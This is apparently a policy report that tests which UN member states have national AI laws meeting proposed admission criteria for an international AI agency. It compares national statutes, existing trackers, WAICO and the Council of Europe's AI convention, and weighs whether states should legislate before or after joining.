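The bill was still before a Commons committee, and had not been voted down, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a session, and unfinished government bills normally lapse when that happens.

If an agency had given credit for pending bills, Canada would have gained credit in June 2022 and lost it two and a half years later. Other countries might have lifted trade restrictions in return during that time, even though the bill never required Canadian companies to do anything differently.

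The agency would also have struggled to decide which version of the bill to score, and Canada's result on the developer test would have depended on that choice. The original text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so it was unclear whether the bill covered general-purpose models. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would have put duties on developers of these models, but Parliament adopted neither the original bill nor the amendments.

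Making a country wait a month for its final vote does little harm, even if it seems pedantic when the bill is nearly certain to pass. Admitting the country early would require the agency to forecast votes in foreign parliaments, which is not a natural job for an AI agency. Those forecasts could also be wrong, since many people probably thought Brazil's bill was nearly certain to pass after the Senate vote.

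Nothing binding has replaced Canada's act. A voluntary code from 2023 covers risk assessment and testing by developers of advanced generative AI, but it carries no penalties. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2024, does research. A government directive regulates only automated decisions made by federal departments. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would not bring the old act back wholesale. Buza and Taha note that Canada and the EU issued a joint statement on AI safety and governance in October 2026, but it puts no duties on companies.

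Ontario passed a law in 2024 that covers AI in public bodies, along with cybersecurity and children's data. Shanghai's regulation gave China a rating of "partial" on the statute test, but Ontario's law does not do the same for Canada because it is not specifically about AI and does not regulate developers.

### India's guidelines and existing laws

India has decided not to legislate for now. The AI governance guidelines that its technology ministry published in November 2025 conclude that existing laws can handle many of the risks and that the country does not currently need a separate AI act. They set out seven principles and propose a group of officials to coordinate policy, a committee of experts, and a testing role for the AI Safety Institute. None of these bodies could fine a developer.

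India's existing laws are substantial but, like Japan's general laws, earn no points. The Information Technology Act of 2000 covers online crime and lets the government block content. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (roughly $27 million), although its main duties do not apply until 2027. Consumer and criminal law cover fraud and impersonation, whether or not the culprit used AI.

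In February 2026 India's IT ministry amended its rules under the Information Technology Act to cover AI-generated content. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the output and, where technically feasible, attach permanent information about its origin. A service that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post. India relies here on the threat of lawsuits instead of fines, but losing that protection could cost a large service far more than many of the fines described earlier.

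India partly meets the binding-duty test because the rules put duties on AI suppliers but cover only synthetic content. As in China, though on a much smaller scale, a ministry is making AI rules under an older law. India fails the developer test because labelling a video does not require anyone to find out what else the model can do.

### Chile, Kenya and Nigeria

Chile's government introduced an AI bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies sent it to the Senate in late 2025. No final Senate vote is known. The bill would ban some uses of AI and regulate high-risk systems. The country's new data protection agency, which was due to start work on 1 December 2026, would enforce it. The bill appears to require companies to report serious incidents involving any type of AI. If so, Chile would pass the developer test for the same reason as Vietnam.

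A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2026 would sort AI systems by risk and create an AI commissioner to supervise them. Schwab and colleagues count the duties that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting for AI providers among the most demanding in their sample. But the Kenyan bill's heaviest duties are for high-risk uses, so they might not apply to a general-purpose model until someone built a hiring tool or a medical product on it. Kenya would therefore probably get only a partial rating on the developer test.

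Nigeria's main AI proposal is part of a wider bill on the digital economy and online government. It would let regulators demand information from AI suppliers and suspend unsafe systems, and would require suppliers of high-risk AI to assess their systems' impact every year. Despite these powers, the bill would fail the statute test because it is not specifically about AI. Kyrgyzstan failed for the same reason after putting its AI rules in a digital code. Nigeria would pass if its legislators moved the AI chapter, unchanged, into a separate act.

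### Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and South Africa

Australia dropped its plan for mandatory AI "guardrails" in December 2025, and the Digital Duty of Care Bill introduced in October 2026 is about online platforms. But enforceable codes have required AI companion chatbots to protect children from harmful content since March 2026, and the online safety regulator can demand information and order compliance. Australia therefore partially meets both the binding-duty and authority tests.

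Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools for AI in general. Switzerland plans to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and amend its laws sector by sector, and South Africa is still working on a national policy.

### How these countries score

For each country with a bill, the table gives its current score, then the score it would have if the bill had passed unchanged, the bill's rules were in force and any new regulator was operating.

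| Country | Statute | Binding duty | Developer | Authority | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Fail → Pass | Fail → Pass | Fail → Pass | Fail → Pass | Fail → Fail |
| Chile | Fail → Pass | Fail → Pass | Fail → Pass | Fail → Pass | Fail → Fail |
| Kenya | Fail → Pass | Fail → Pass | Fail → Partial | Fail → Pass | Fail → Fail |
| Nigeria | Fail → Fail | Fail → Pass | Fail → Partial | Fail → Pass | Fail → Fail |
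| United Kingdom | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Canada | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| India | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Australia | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| Singapore | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Switzerland | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| South Africa | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Of the bills in this section, only Brazil's and Chile's would fully pass the developer test as drafted. The second scores for Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are provisional, because legislators may still change the texts and the duties on model developers are open to interpretation. Brazil's scores are firmer, but they are based on the Senate's version of the bill, and the Chamber has spent more than a year and a half working on its own.

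## How many states pass each test and which are left out

Of the 193 UN members, 34 have a law specifically about AI in force. Only nine fully pass the statute, binding-duty, developer and authority tests, and no state passes the trade test. An agency could therefore open with 34 members, nine or none, depending on which tests it applied.

### The scores together

| States | UN members | Statute | Binding duty | Developer | Authority | Trade |
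|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, South Korea | 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The other 19 EU states, Kazakhstan | 20 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| Vietnam | 1 | Pass | Partial | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| China | 1 | Partial | Pass | Partial | Pass | Fail |
| United States | 1 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Fail |
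| Japan, Russia, Peru, El Salvador | 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Australia | 1 | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| India | 1 | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| All others | 155 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Number passing** | | **34** | **30** | **30** | **11** | **0** |
| **Number with a partial** | | **2** | **4** | **2** | **22** | **0** |
| **Number failing** | | **157** | **159** | **161** | **160** | **193** |

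Taiwan passes the statute test but is not a UN member, so these totals leave it out.

Thirty-four states have AI statutes: the 27 EU states, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Russia, Peru and El Salvador. The statutes in Peru and El Salvador are easy to overlook because they mainly promote the AI industry.

The passes are more certain than the fails. Of the 155 states that fail every test, 141 are scored as failing only because no AI law is known there. The number of states with a statute would rise to 37 if the EU AI Act or an equivalent national law has taken effect in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein since June.

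Singapore's fail on the statute test should also be rechecked, because Schwab and colleagues classify three of its 13 AI instruments as binding law and describe one of the three as "horizontal", their term for rules that are specifically about AI and apply in every field. The United Arab Emirates might earn a partial on the binding-duty test, because the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, restricts some commercial uses of AI through its data protection rules. Two Emirati AI bodies also have enforcement powers, and one has existed only since June 2026.

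The next table counts the states that fully pass each combination of tests.

| Combination | States | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and developer | 30 | EU 27, South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan |
| Statute and binding duty; binding duty and developer; all three | 29 | EU 27, South Korea, Kazakhstan |
| Statute and authority; developer and authority; all three | 10 | Eight EU states, South Korea, Vietnam |
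| Binding duty and authority | 10 | Eight EU states, South Korea, China |
| Statute, binding duty and authority; binding duty, developer and authority; all four | 9 | Eight EU states, South Korea |
| Any combination with trade | 0 | None |

Most of the excluded states fail the authority test, mainly because 19 EU states had no confirmed national regulator. If an agency accepted the EU's AI Office as the regulator for all 27 EU states, 28 states would pass the first four tests.

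The zero for trade means less than it seems to, because no founding member could meet this condition before the agency existed.

### How the total changes with the rules

| Rule for admission | States | Change from 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI statute | 34 | |
| National administrative rules also count | 35 | Adds China |
| The law must carry penalties | 29 | Drops Japan, Russia, Peru, El Salvador and Vietnam |
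| A grace period on enforcement disqualifies | 33 | Drops South Korea |
| The EU counts as one member | 8 | Replaces 27 states with one |
| Penalties, no grace period, EU as one member | 2 | Leaves the EU and Kazakhstan |
| At least a partial on the first four tests | 32 | Adds China and the United States; drops Japan, Russia, Peru and El Salvador |

If administrative rules count, China is the only additional state that passes in full. India would rise from a fail to a partial pass because its ministry's rules cover only AI-generated content. If the agency accepted administrative rules and required penalties, 30 states would qualify, the same 30 that pass the binding-duty test.

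A penalty requirement excludes five states, though Vietnam could qualify as soon as its government issues the decree on fines. The other four would need new legislation, except perhaps Peru, where new regulations might be enough.

The effect of a rule against grace periods depends on its wording. A narrow rule against delaying enforcement of duties that already apply would exclude only one known state, South Korea, whose grace period should end in about seven weeks. A broader rule against any law that phases in its duties or gives companies extra time for older products would also exclude the whole EU, Vietnam, Russia and Peru. That would leave Japan, Kazakhstan and El Salvador, two of which pass only because they impose no enforceable duties on companies and so need no transition period. An agency that wants to avoid delays should therefore ask whether a new product has to comply today.

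How the EU is counted changes the total far more than any other choice. Its 27 members make up 79% of the states that pass the statute test, and they all pass because of one regulation. If each had a vote, they could outvote the other seven states even where the charter required a two-thirds majority, and EU law would often oblige them to vote together. If the EU had a single vote, that vote would count the same as El Salvador's. Counting the EU as one member would also leave South Korea as the only one to pass the first four tests, because the EU as a whole only partly passes the authority test.

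The test in the last row of the table gives the most useful list. It includes the two countries that build most frontier models and excludes countries whose AI laws require almost nothing of companies. The United States' place on the list depends on California, because all of its partial scores come from state law.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues mapped 19 governments and the EU itself. They chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, so the United States and China are missing. In June and July 2026 five researchers went through laws, decrees, guidelines, strategies and bills, and accepted only the official texts as evidence. They found 101 relevant documents and divided these into provisions on four matters:

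- assessing systemic risk
- testing models and verifying claims about them
- banning certain uses or abilities, and monitoring for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers recorded 205 absences, each after a completed search found nothing. A language model helped extract and classify about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked every field against the original.

Of the 382 provisions identified, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Eleven jurisdictions have some coverage of all four matters. Five of them (the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil) have more than one provision on each matter. The other six are France, Germany, South Korea, India, Kenya and Singapore.

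Outside the EU, those five jurisdictions do badly on the five tests. The United Kingdom and Brazil fail all of them, Japan passes one, and Australia partly passes two. South Korea passes four tests but is not among those jurisdictions, because its only provision on incident reporting is voluntary guidance for financial companies. The two results are compatible because Schwab and colleagues counted guidance and bills as well as laws, and a ministry can cover many topics in guidance that nobody has to follow. They warn against mistaking this kind of activity for legal force.

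The two counts agree on binding duties. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide rules in force that require AI providers to assess risk. In their sample, only the EU, its members France and Germany, and South Korea pass the developer test. Vietnam and Kazakhstan also pass but were not in the sample. Their finding that no provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious incidents also leaves out Vietnam, which has such a duty.

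The paper is inconsistent about whether South Korea requires developers to evaluate their models. According to its abstract, no such duty exists outside the EU, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean act as one. That article mainly supports voluntary certification, so the abstract is probably right. South Korea passes the developer test either way.

The EU leads the mapping partly because of the method. The researchers acknowledge that they based their definitions and four categories partly on the EU AI Act, so a country that regulates AI very differently would tend to appear to have fewer rules than it does. Little of an AI statute shows up in the data if it does not cover general-purpose models. Peru, for example, appears only because of a criminal law.

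### Twenty-four countries and a Chinese sponsor

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual conference hosted by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Cyberspace Administration also writes most of China's AI rules. The members of the writing group all came from Chinese institutions or the World Internet Conference. One of the three co-leads works at the University of Cambridge, and the outside contributors included Huawei, Baidu and several European research and standards bodies.

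The assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public information, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. They describe countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements". They report the results as shares of the 24 countries and give no overall scores or rankings.

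| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Control over deployment | About a fifth |

At least 13 of the 24 countries reach the second tier for law, but only six pass the statute test: France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The numbers differ because a country can reach the second tier with an AI rule of almost any kind and an official investigation of, or decision against, a specific AI product. The rule can be local, cover a single industry, or be a bill that the legislature has not passed. Brazil's bill would therefore meet the rule requirement.

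The sponsorship is a reason for caution, especially because the criteria count departmental rules as law, which gives China full credit for the measures it relies on most. But counting those rules helps only one country on the statute test, so it cannot explain the gap between six and at least 13. A bigger problem is that readers cannot check how the assessors rated any particular country.

The testing figure also measures something different from the developer test. A country can reach the second tier if institutions there publish results from attacks on specific models and tests of whole AI systems, even if no law requires developers to cooperate. The United Kingdom could do well on this indicator without such a law.

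Both studies found incident reporting to be rare, despite their different sponsors and methods. Schwab and colleagues recorded no reporting duty in eight of their 20 jurisdictions. A state can pass the developer test by imposing any one of three duties: risk assessment, incident reporting or model testing. If an agency required risk assessment, 29 states would pass, because Vietnam would drop out. If it required incident reporting, the 27 EU states and Vietnam would pass, for a total of 28. Only the EU states clearly require model testing, and only they impose all three duties.

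### Why other trackers give higher numbers

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) lists 68 countries, twice as many as pass the statute test. The union, an organisation of national parliaments, counts resolutions, inquiries, working groups and debates as well as legislation. Burkina Faso is on the list because its assembly questioned a minister about AI in March 2025 and expected to receive a digital bill that mentions AI.

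Many of the other entries are bills. Bahrain's upper house approved a separate AI law of 38 articles in April 2024, but the lower house was still reviewing it, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Costa Rica has discussed three AI bills and Argentina many more. Colombia passed a law in July 2025 that raises the penalties for identity fraud committed with AI, but it amends the penal code, so Colombia, like Uzbekistan, fails the statute test.

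Counts of national policy profiles can be even larger. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI policy database has 89 state profiles, but Schwab and colleagues point out that these often list a country's policies without showing what duties they impose or on whom. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers only 29 jurisdictions but mixes laws with strategies and voluntary standards. Its entry for Argentina lists recommendations for the public sector and bills that the country's congress has not passed. IAPP warns that its map does not show how active each country is, so 29 is not a count of AI laws either.

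Comparitech's count of 33 countries comes closest to 34, but only by coincidence. Its list includes China and omits Russia. It also includes at most one of Japan and Peru, because five of its six non-EU countries are China, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam.

Comparitech also scores each country out of 14. Denmark, France and Greece score highest, with 13 each, although Greece still had no designated AI regulator in June. The score reflects the range of subjects that a country's laws cover, such as deepfakes and hiring. Only one of its 11 measures concerns the regulator, so a country can rank first without having designated one.

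### Who is left out

Requiring a full pass on the statute test would exclude 159 UN members. This table counts Cyprus as European and Kazakhstan as Asian.

| Region | UN members | Pass the statute test | Left out | Pass the first four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 44 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Asia | 46 | 4 | 42 | 1 |
| Americas | 35 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| Africa | 54 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Oceania | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

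In Europe, the excluded states are the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova, Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Albania, Andorra, Monaco and San Marino. Several hope to join the EU, and joining would give them an AI law at once.

The Asian states left out include China and India, the continent's two most populous countries, as well as Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Thailand, Türkiye, Israel and every Gulf state. Vietnam is the only member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that passes. ASEAN has AI guidelines, but *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) explains that each government decides whether to adopt and enforce them. The EU AI Act qualified all EU members at once, but the ASEAN guidelines therefore cannot do the same for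 ASEAN members.

In the Americas, the excluded countries include the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Colombia. Australia, New Zealand and the 12 Pacific island states are also excluded. Every African country is excluded too, including Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia.

The 34 states that pass have about 930 million people, roughly one in nine worldwide. The World Bank classifies all of them as high-income or, like Vietnam, upper-middle-income. Norway, Switzerland, Singapore and the United States are among the richest countries in the world and do not pass, so wealth alone does not explain which states legislate. Among the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, the rich ones were better prepared overall, but the upper-middle-income group did about as well as the three poorer countries.

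The requirement works worst at including the states where AI is built. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, and neither fully passes the statute test. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, though Schwab and colleagues place them below the frontier on estimated computing power. France could join the agency, but Canada could not. Neither could the United Kingdom, which has Google DeepMind and the best-known government testing body.

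The agency would include only part of the AI chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Japan supplies other equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. All three pass the statute test. The agency would leave out the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan, whose factories make them.

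### What an agency could do without them

An agency of the 34 would still cover a large market. Its members could agree to require developers to meet the agency's standards before selling to their citizens, as the EU already does with its own rules. American developers would find it costly to leave the European, Japanese and South Korean markets all at once. The members would first have to change their laws, because some, such as Japan and Russia, impose no enforceable safety duties on frontier developers.

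The agency could also combine incident reports. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires one organisation to report on its own system, and that no body combines the reports. Suppose attackers use the same weakness to take over AI agents at three companies, one in Germany, one in Italy and one in Vietnam. Each incident might look minor to the authority that receives the report. An agency that received all three reports could spot the pattern and warn everyone. It would need only a few members to start.

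Control over chip-making equipment gives stronger influence but is hard to use. The Netherlands and Japan could refuse to supply chip factories in countries without the agency's approval. That would hurt Taiwan first and then every buyer of AI chips, including the agency's members. The United States, which both countries depend on for their defence, would also object.

### What it could not do

An agency without the United States and China could not supervise frontier AI where companies develop it. The IAIO's frontier licence would apply before training begins, but this agency would first encounter most models when they reached its members' markets. It would have no right to inspect models that American or Chinese laboratories used only internally, or to receive reports of accidents during testing. At most, members could share what the EU's AI Office learns from developers.

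Trade restrictions would hurt the members more than the countries they were meant to influence, because the main AI producers would be outside the club. If the members banned AI products from uncertified countries, they would lose nearly all of the leading models. The threat of a ban works when the club contains the main producers and only a few small states are outside.

Without Taiwan, the agency could not trace most advanced chips from the factory. It also could not stop a developer from training a model in a country outside the agency. These countries would include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are both building very large data centres.

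The absence of most of the other 159 states would matter much less for frontier safety. Tuvalu and Bhutan, for example, have no large data centres to inspect. But by excluding so many states, the agency would lose evidence of harm and a claim to speak for the world. AI systems can fail in Lagos or Dhaka in ways that nobody sees in Brussels, for instance in languages that developers test less, and the agency would have no member government there to report the failure.

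The Council of Europe's AI convention has already had this problem. Schwab and colleagues report that none of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate it was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final. States that see an agency's rules only once they are finished have less reason to adopt them, and they now have an alternative in China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Qiao and colleagues note that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

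An excluded state could also respond by passing a law it cannot enforce. Arias Rivera (2026) argues in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* that a bill now before Colombia's House of Representatives copies the EU's structure without the institutions and expertise to make it work. If the agency required only a statute, Colombia would qualify as soon as the law took effect, though its regulator might be no better able to examine a model than before.

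## Whether the law should come before or after joining

No international AI agreement that states are now joining or negotiating appears to require a national AI law first. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and the Council of Europe's AI convention are treaties. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI is a political statement, and the United Kingdom's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. All four seem to require less of a state than the IAIO would, so their terms are only a rough guide for it. But their lists of participants show which countries such an agency would lose if it required the law before joining.

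### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (Bu, Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that no country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July and seven more states signed the next day. On 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported. China had ratified the agreement on 6 November, before any other founder.

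*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 of the 38. It comes from SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. The table counts Russia as European and Georgia as Asian.

| Region | Named founders | Pass the statute test |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | Kazakhstan, Vietnam |
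| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | None |
| Americas (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | None |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Russia |

Three of the 37 pass the statute test (Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Russia), and the unnamed founder could raise the number to four at most. China passes only partially, so if a statute had been required, WAICO would have opened without the country that proposed it and hosts its headquarters. None of the 37 passes all of the first four tests, because Kazakhstan falls short on authority, Vietnam on penalties and Russia on everything except the statute.

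SESEC reports that any state can join. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV says that the agreement has provisions on membership and that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. Neither account mentions a national AI law requirement. One could still exist, because neither account quotes the membership article, and an organisation open to every state can still set conditions or vote on applicants. The word "unnecessary" also leaves room for constraints that the members later decide they need.

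Requiring members to have a national AI law would make little sense for the work WAICO plans to do. Its priorities are training officials, sharing technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. A government can send engineers on a course without having a regulator. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) also lists "global governance" as an aim of the agreement, but the published descriptions include no inspections or certification.

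Technical standards could change this, because most members would need new laws if they later had to apply common standards to companies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. SESEC doubts that WAICO can easily balance helping members with limited technology against setting standards, and it leaves open whether members would adopt Chinese standards.

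WAICO's 37 states have far more people than the 34 states with AI statutes, about 3.3 billion compared with about 930 million. A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that the 37 states have nearly half the world's territory and population, but their share of the population is closer to 40%.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets a duty that applies once a state has joined. Each party must "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures that give effect to the convention's principles, such as transparency, accountability and privacy. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the drafters chose this phrase so that laws older than the convention could count.

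The UK, for example, could cite its data protection and equality laws without passing an AI act. The convention's principles apply directly to public authorities, but for private companies a party can either apply them or take "other appropriate measures". A state could therefore comply fully with the convention and still fail the binding-duty test.

The 11 non-European states that took part in the negotiations may sign directly, while any other non-European state needs the unanimous approval of existing members. A single government can therefore block an applicant for reasons unrelated to AI. With a national AI law requirement, applicants would at least know what they had to do.

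The EU, the UK, the US and seven other states signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Of those ten, only the EU has an AI statute that would meet the requirement. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory had ratified it on the day it opened, and it is unclear how many have since.

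After joining the convention, a state must report to the other parties within two years and set up or designate a body to oversee compliance. LexBlog considers the chance of enforcement against a party remote, and expects the pressure to comply to come from other governments reading the reports.

### The September call and the Manchester Compact

The 21 governments and the European Commission want AI companies to be required to test frontier models before release. They also want qualified outside experts to assess the models, with enough access to judge the risks. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their largest models but does not itself require outside assessment, so even the EU would need to add that requirement.

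The signatories ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring governments together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc's account does not describe a national law as a condition of joining. But mandatory testing requires a law, so the governments have in effect called for legislation that several of them lack.

Stanciuc names eight of the 21 signatories. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have binding testing duties through the EU AI Act, while Australia, Canada, Norway and Singapore have none. Only the EU clearly requires model testing, so the number of signatories with binding testing duties should equal the number of EU members among the 21. That is at least four. It cannot be all 21, because the signatories include states in Africa and Asia, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia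 and Australia* (2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The UK's own plan is the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham would seek agreement on these principles before there is a British law, so the UK would be asking other governments to accept checks that its own law does not yet provide for.

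Requiring the law before joining would be awkward for the G20. France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and South Korea are the only six of its 19 member countries that pass the statute test. China and the United States partly pass, and the other 11 fail. Only Italy and South Korea pass all of the first four tests.

| Initiative | AI law needed to join? | Duties after joining | Pass the statute test |
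|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | None reported | Cooperation; any firmer duties unclear | 3 of 37 named founders |
| Framework Convention | No | Adopt or maintain measures; report within two years | 1 of the first 10 signatories |
| September call | No; political statement | None | 4 of 8 named countries |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Not settled | 6 of 19 G20 countries |

A law requirement would often exclude the governments promoting international rules. Norway's prime minister helped lead the September call. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to support it, according to Uuk. Norway, Canada, the UK and China all lack a national AI act.

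### The case for the law first

A government that wants something from an agency has much more reason to pass a required law before it joins than afterwards. EU enlargement is the best evidence for this. Candidates have to bring their laws into line with the EU's before they join, and few treaties lead to as much legal change. Serbia, which joined WAICO without an AI law, will have to be ready to apply the AI Act on the day it enters the EU.

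The EU had trouble when it let states join before they had finished the required reforms. Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007 with judicial and anti-corruption reforms unfinished, and the Commission monitored both countries through a special procedure that it did not close until 2023.

Requiring the law before joining would encourage states to pass it only if they valued membership enough. The EU offers its members a huge market, open borders and large subsidies. An AI agency might offer access to chips and models, which would matter a lot to Kazakhstan but very little to the United States, which already has both. The incentive would therefore be strongest for countries with no frontier developers, and their laws have the least effect on frontier safety.

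Fairness is another reason to require the law before joining. South Korean companies already have to label AI content and manage risks, and Seoul might reasonably object if a country with no such rules got the same vote and the same access to members' markets. Under this requirement, every country would take on the burden of regulation before getting the benefits of membership.

The reply is that equal duties do not require equal starting dates, since a treaty can give all members the same deadline, after which their duties are the same. Requiring a law before joining would not make duties equal either if any AI statute counted, even El Salvador's. Fairness is therefore a stronger reason to specify what the law must contain than to demand it before joining.

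The most serious argument for requiring the law first is that states may otherwise join and never enforce the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states join first and then requires them to pass national laws with penalties. Nearly every country has joined, but more than 20 years after the convention took effect in 1997, over a quarter of members still lacked legislation covering all its main requirements. Even the United States, which ratified in April 1997, did not pass its implementing law until October 1998.

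The missing law may do little harm in a small country with no chemical industry. A missing AI law could do more, because a company can rent computing power in a country where it has no office and nobody monitors it. If that country were a member of the AI agency in good standing, its membership might wrongly reassure other governments.

There is a precedent for requiring states to meet a domestic condition before joining. The World Meteorological Organization's founding treaty, its *Convention*, lets a UN member accede if it is a state "having a Meteorological Service". The organisation has about 190 members despite this condition. But almost every government already had a weather service or wanted one, because it is useful even to a country outside the organisation, whereas far fewer governments have an AI statute.

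The meteorologists also asked for an institution rather than a law. An AI agency could do the same by requiring each applicant to name an office responsible for AI, with staff who answer incident reports. Most governments could do that in months. The agency would then have a contact in every member state, though the office might have no power over companies.

### The case for legislating after joining

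WAICO, which did not require states to pass an AI law before joining, went from proposal to 38 founding members in about 16 months. Over a much longer period, only seven UN members outside the EU have brought AI statutes into force. An agency that wants incident reports from Kenya and Indonesia, or a say over where companies build data centres, cannot wait for every parliament to pass an AI law.

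A large membership is useful only if the members can act together. WAICO has attracted so many governments partly because it seems to ask little of them, and an agency that inspected regulators could not expect to attract as many. But even that agency would get more members if it required a promise to legislate rather than a finished law, and it could hold them to the promise later.

If a country legislates after joining, the agency could also lend it legal drafters, much as ICAO's members lent aviation experts to the Kyrgyz Republic. Legislating before joining is harder until the agency publishes its standards, because a parliament has to guess what they will be and may have to amend its new law within a year or two.

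Neither point is decisive. The agency could send drafters to applicants as well as members. It could also include applicants as observers, a status WAICO's Council can grant to non-member states. Only the founders would have to guess what the standards will be, since later applicants can read them. Under the IAIO plan, the founders would already have regulated their AI industries, so they would have the least need to guess.

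Advocates of letting states pass the law after joining also hope this would bring in the United States. The best evidence is that the US signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 without a federal AI law. A president can sign a treaty alone but cannot make Congress pass an act. If the law had to come first, an American government that favoured the agency would have to get a bill through both chambers before it could apply.

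The order might make less difference than this suggests, because American legislators have sometimes insisted on passing the law first. The US signed the Genocide Convention in 1948. The Senate approved it in February 1986 on the condition that Congress pass the implementing law before ratification, and the US became a party only in November 1988. Even under a rule that let states pass the law after joining, the US might therefore sign years before it became a member.

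The larger obstacle is that the current administration rejects global governance of AI, whether the law must come before or after joining. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the midterms will make a global pact easier to reach, and is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees an opening to discuss global governance with Congress but expects it to take time. The United States could meet either rule if Congress passed a frontier AI law, but a promise to legislate would mean little if Congress didn't follow through.

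Experience with the chemical weapons treaty and the EU's two early entrants suggests that governments do slow down once they have joined, as supporters of requiring a law first argue. But that requirement would initially exclude the UK, Canada and Norway, which an agency would want involved while it wrote its standards. A sensible agency would let such states join but withhold certification, and any trade benefits that come with it, until their laws were in force. ICAO membership and access to the American aviation market are already separate in this way.

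### Provisional membership

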